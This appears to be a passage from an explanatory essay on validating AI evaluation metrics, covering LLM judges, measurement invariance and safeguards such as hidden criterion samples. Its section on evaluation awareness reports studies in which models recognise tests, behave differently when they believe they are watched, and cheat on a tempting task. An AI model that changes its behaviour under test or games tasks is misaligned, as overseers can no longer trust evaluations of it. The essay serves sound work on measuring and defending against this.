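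The audit also shows how a parser can affect results. In one experiment, pairs of judges debated their verdicts, which appeared to raise accuracy by up to 0.317. But whenever the parser could not read a judge's first verdict, the program recorded a vote for answer A, and it did not count how often this happened. Yang and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

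### Measurement invariance

A metric can also fail when the judge stays the same but the systems change. If a company validated its metric on systems that often misunderstood the question, the metric may only be good at detecting misunderstandings, and so be little use for comparing newer systems that always understand. In Landesberg's data, for example, when GPT-5 preferred one answer to another, its preference matched the reference scores 98.2 per cent of the time if one answer was deliberately unhelpful, but only 67.6 per cent if both were ordinary. Including the unhelpful answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82.

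Psychologists check for changes of this kind by testing measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if equal ability gives equal expected scores in every group:

E(score | ability, group) = E(score | ability)

Suppose the helpfulness metric's expected score is 20 + 8 × quality for older systems and 28 + 8 × quality for newer ones, perhaps because newer systems use a format that raises their scores. An older system with a quality of 6.5 out of 10 then has an expected score of 72, while a newer, worse system with a quality of 6 has an expected score of 76. Expected scores rank systems perfectly within each group, so a validation study of either group alone would not reveal the problem.

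To test for invariance, the company can have experts rate systems from both groups and fit the regression

score = a + b × quality + c × group + d × (quality × group)

where group is 0 for older systems and 1 for newer ones. Invariance requires both c and d to be zero. In the example, c is 8, which is the bonus for newer systems. A negative d would mean that the metric separates newer systems less well than older ones.

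Noise in the expert ratings can make an invariant metric look biased. Suppose newer systems are truly two points better, b is 8, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.64 within each group. The regression will then estimate c at about 8 × (1 − 0.64) × 2, or 5.8, even if its true value is zero. The company should average more ratings for each system or use a model that accounts for the noise.

If a metric consists of several scores, psychologists can use factor analysis instead. They fit

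X_j = τ_j + λ_j × F + U_j

in each group, where τ_j is the expected score on measure j when the factor F is zero. Equal loadings (λ_j) mean that the same difference in F produces the same difference in scores in both groups. Comparing the groups' averages also requires equal values of τ_j. For a benchmark of right and wrong answers, an evaluator can instead match systems from the two groups on their total scores and look for questions that one group still gets right more often. That could reveal a few leaked questions. But if every question favours newer systems equally, the matching hides the bias, and only an outside criterion can expose it.

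### When a model recognises a test

People usually read a test score as a sign of how a model behaves in ordinary use. This reading fails if the model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for how much a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

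Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.50. Within each company, the newest model did best.

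Even when a model recognises a test, its answers often don't mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) distinguished tests from real requests using the internal activity of six open models, but at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test prompts didn't mention being in a test. The internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention it. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of a test because its answers don't mention one.

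A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for validity only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the 2026 evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a test of two Claude models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The line therefore doubled the gap between the two models, from 23 to 46 percentage points. This result is tentative and comes from one task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that a similar note reduced bias in almost all the models tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had little or no effect on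 their answers.

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what it measured changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. This may help explain the results for Fable 5.2 and *Value Leakage*, because both notes mentioned behaviour as well as the test.

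Awareness of being tested probably changes some models' scores more than others, so it can alter their ranking. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes an assessment in which Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses 60 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for GLM 5.1 and 17 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Awareness can also distort comparisons between versions of one model. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training that reduced covert misbehaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may disappear outside the tests.

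### The case for an imperfect metric

A company that abandons a flawed metric still has to choose among systems, and it may do so based on a few examples that impressed its staff. An automated metric can score thousands of outputs cheaply, apply the same rule to each and let another team repeat the calculation. Even using a judge with a recovery of 21 per cent to select answers gives better results than selecting them at random.

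Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers adopted LLM judges for their low cost and convenience before checking their validity. Low cost is a poor reason to use a metric that makes decisions worse, as in the invented example where it always picks the worst answer. The company needs evidence that the metric beats the realistic alternative for the decision it is making, and it needs to keep collecting it.

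### Safeguards and revalidation

The most useful safeguard is a hidden criterion sample, a set of outputs that people judge independently and that developers cannot use for training or tuning. It should include outputs that the metric selected, because an ordinary random sample contains few of the extreme errors that selection finds. For example, experts could compare the metric's chosen answer with a random alternative for each of 400 prompts, without knowing which is which. The chosen answer's win rate would have a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The sample should be replaced regularly, since every decision based on the results reveals something about it. Developers' own test results are a poor substitute. In the contest for industrial agents, public scores did not reliably predict hidden ones.

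Revalidation should follow a schedule, so it doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem. A company might repeat the check every six months, and also whenever it changes the judge, starts training on the metric or adds a new generation of systems. If the metric's average has risen from 70 to 80 while expert ratings of the same systems have stayed at 6.5, the higher scores probably reflect something other than helpfulness. The company can look for evaluation awareness by comparing the systems' behaviour in tests with their behaviour on similar requests from real users.

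Between these checks, the company should keep the same version of every part of the judge, including the prompt and parser. Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting how many verdicts the parser could read, how the program handled the rest, and how often swapping two answers changed the verdict. If a provider withdraws the judge model, the company should run the old and new judges on the same outputs before switching. Keeping the judge fixed makes scores comparable over time, but it does not stop developers from learning the judge's weaknesses.

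Finally, the company should state which uses its evidence supports. Usami and colleagues tested one judge on 485 examples, and it passed their overall standard. But on the 154 examples about following precise instructions, it chose the better answer only 58 times under the stricter of two prompts, with ties counted as misses. The judge's stated uses should therefore exclude this one. Similarly, a company that has validated its helpfulness metric only by ranking whole systems could publish the ranking, but should say it has not tested the metric for choosing single answers, training models or setting a minimum standard for release.
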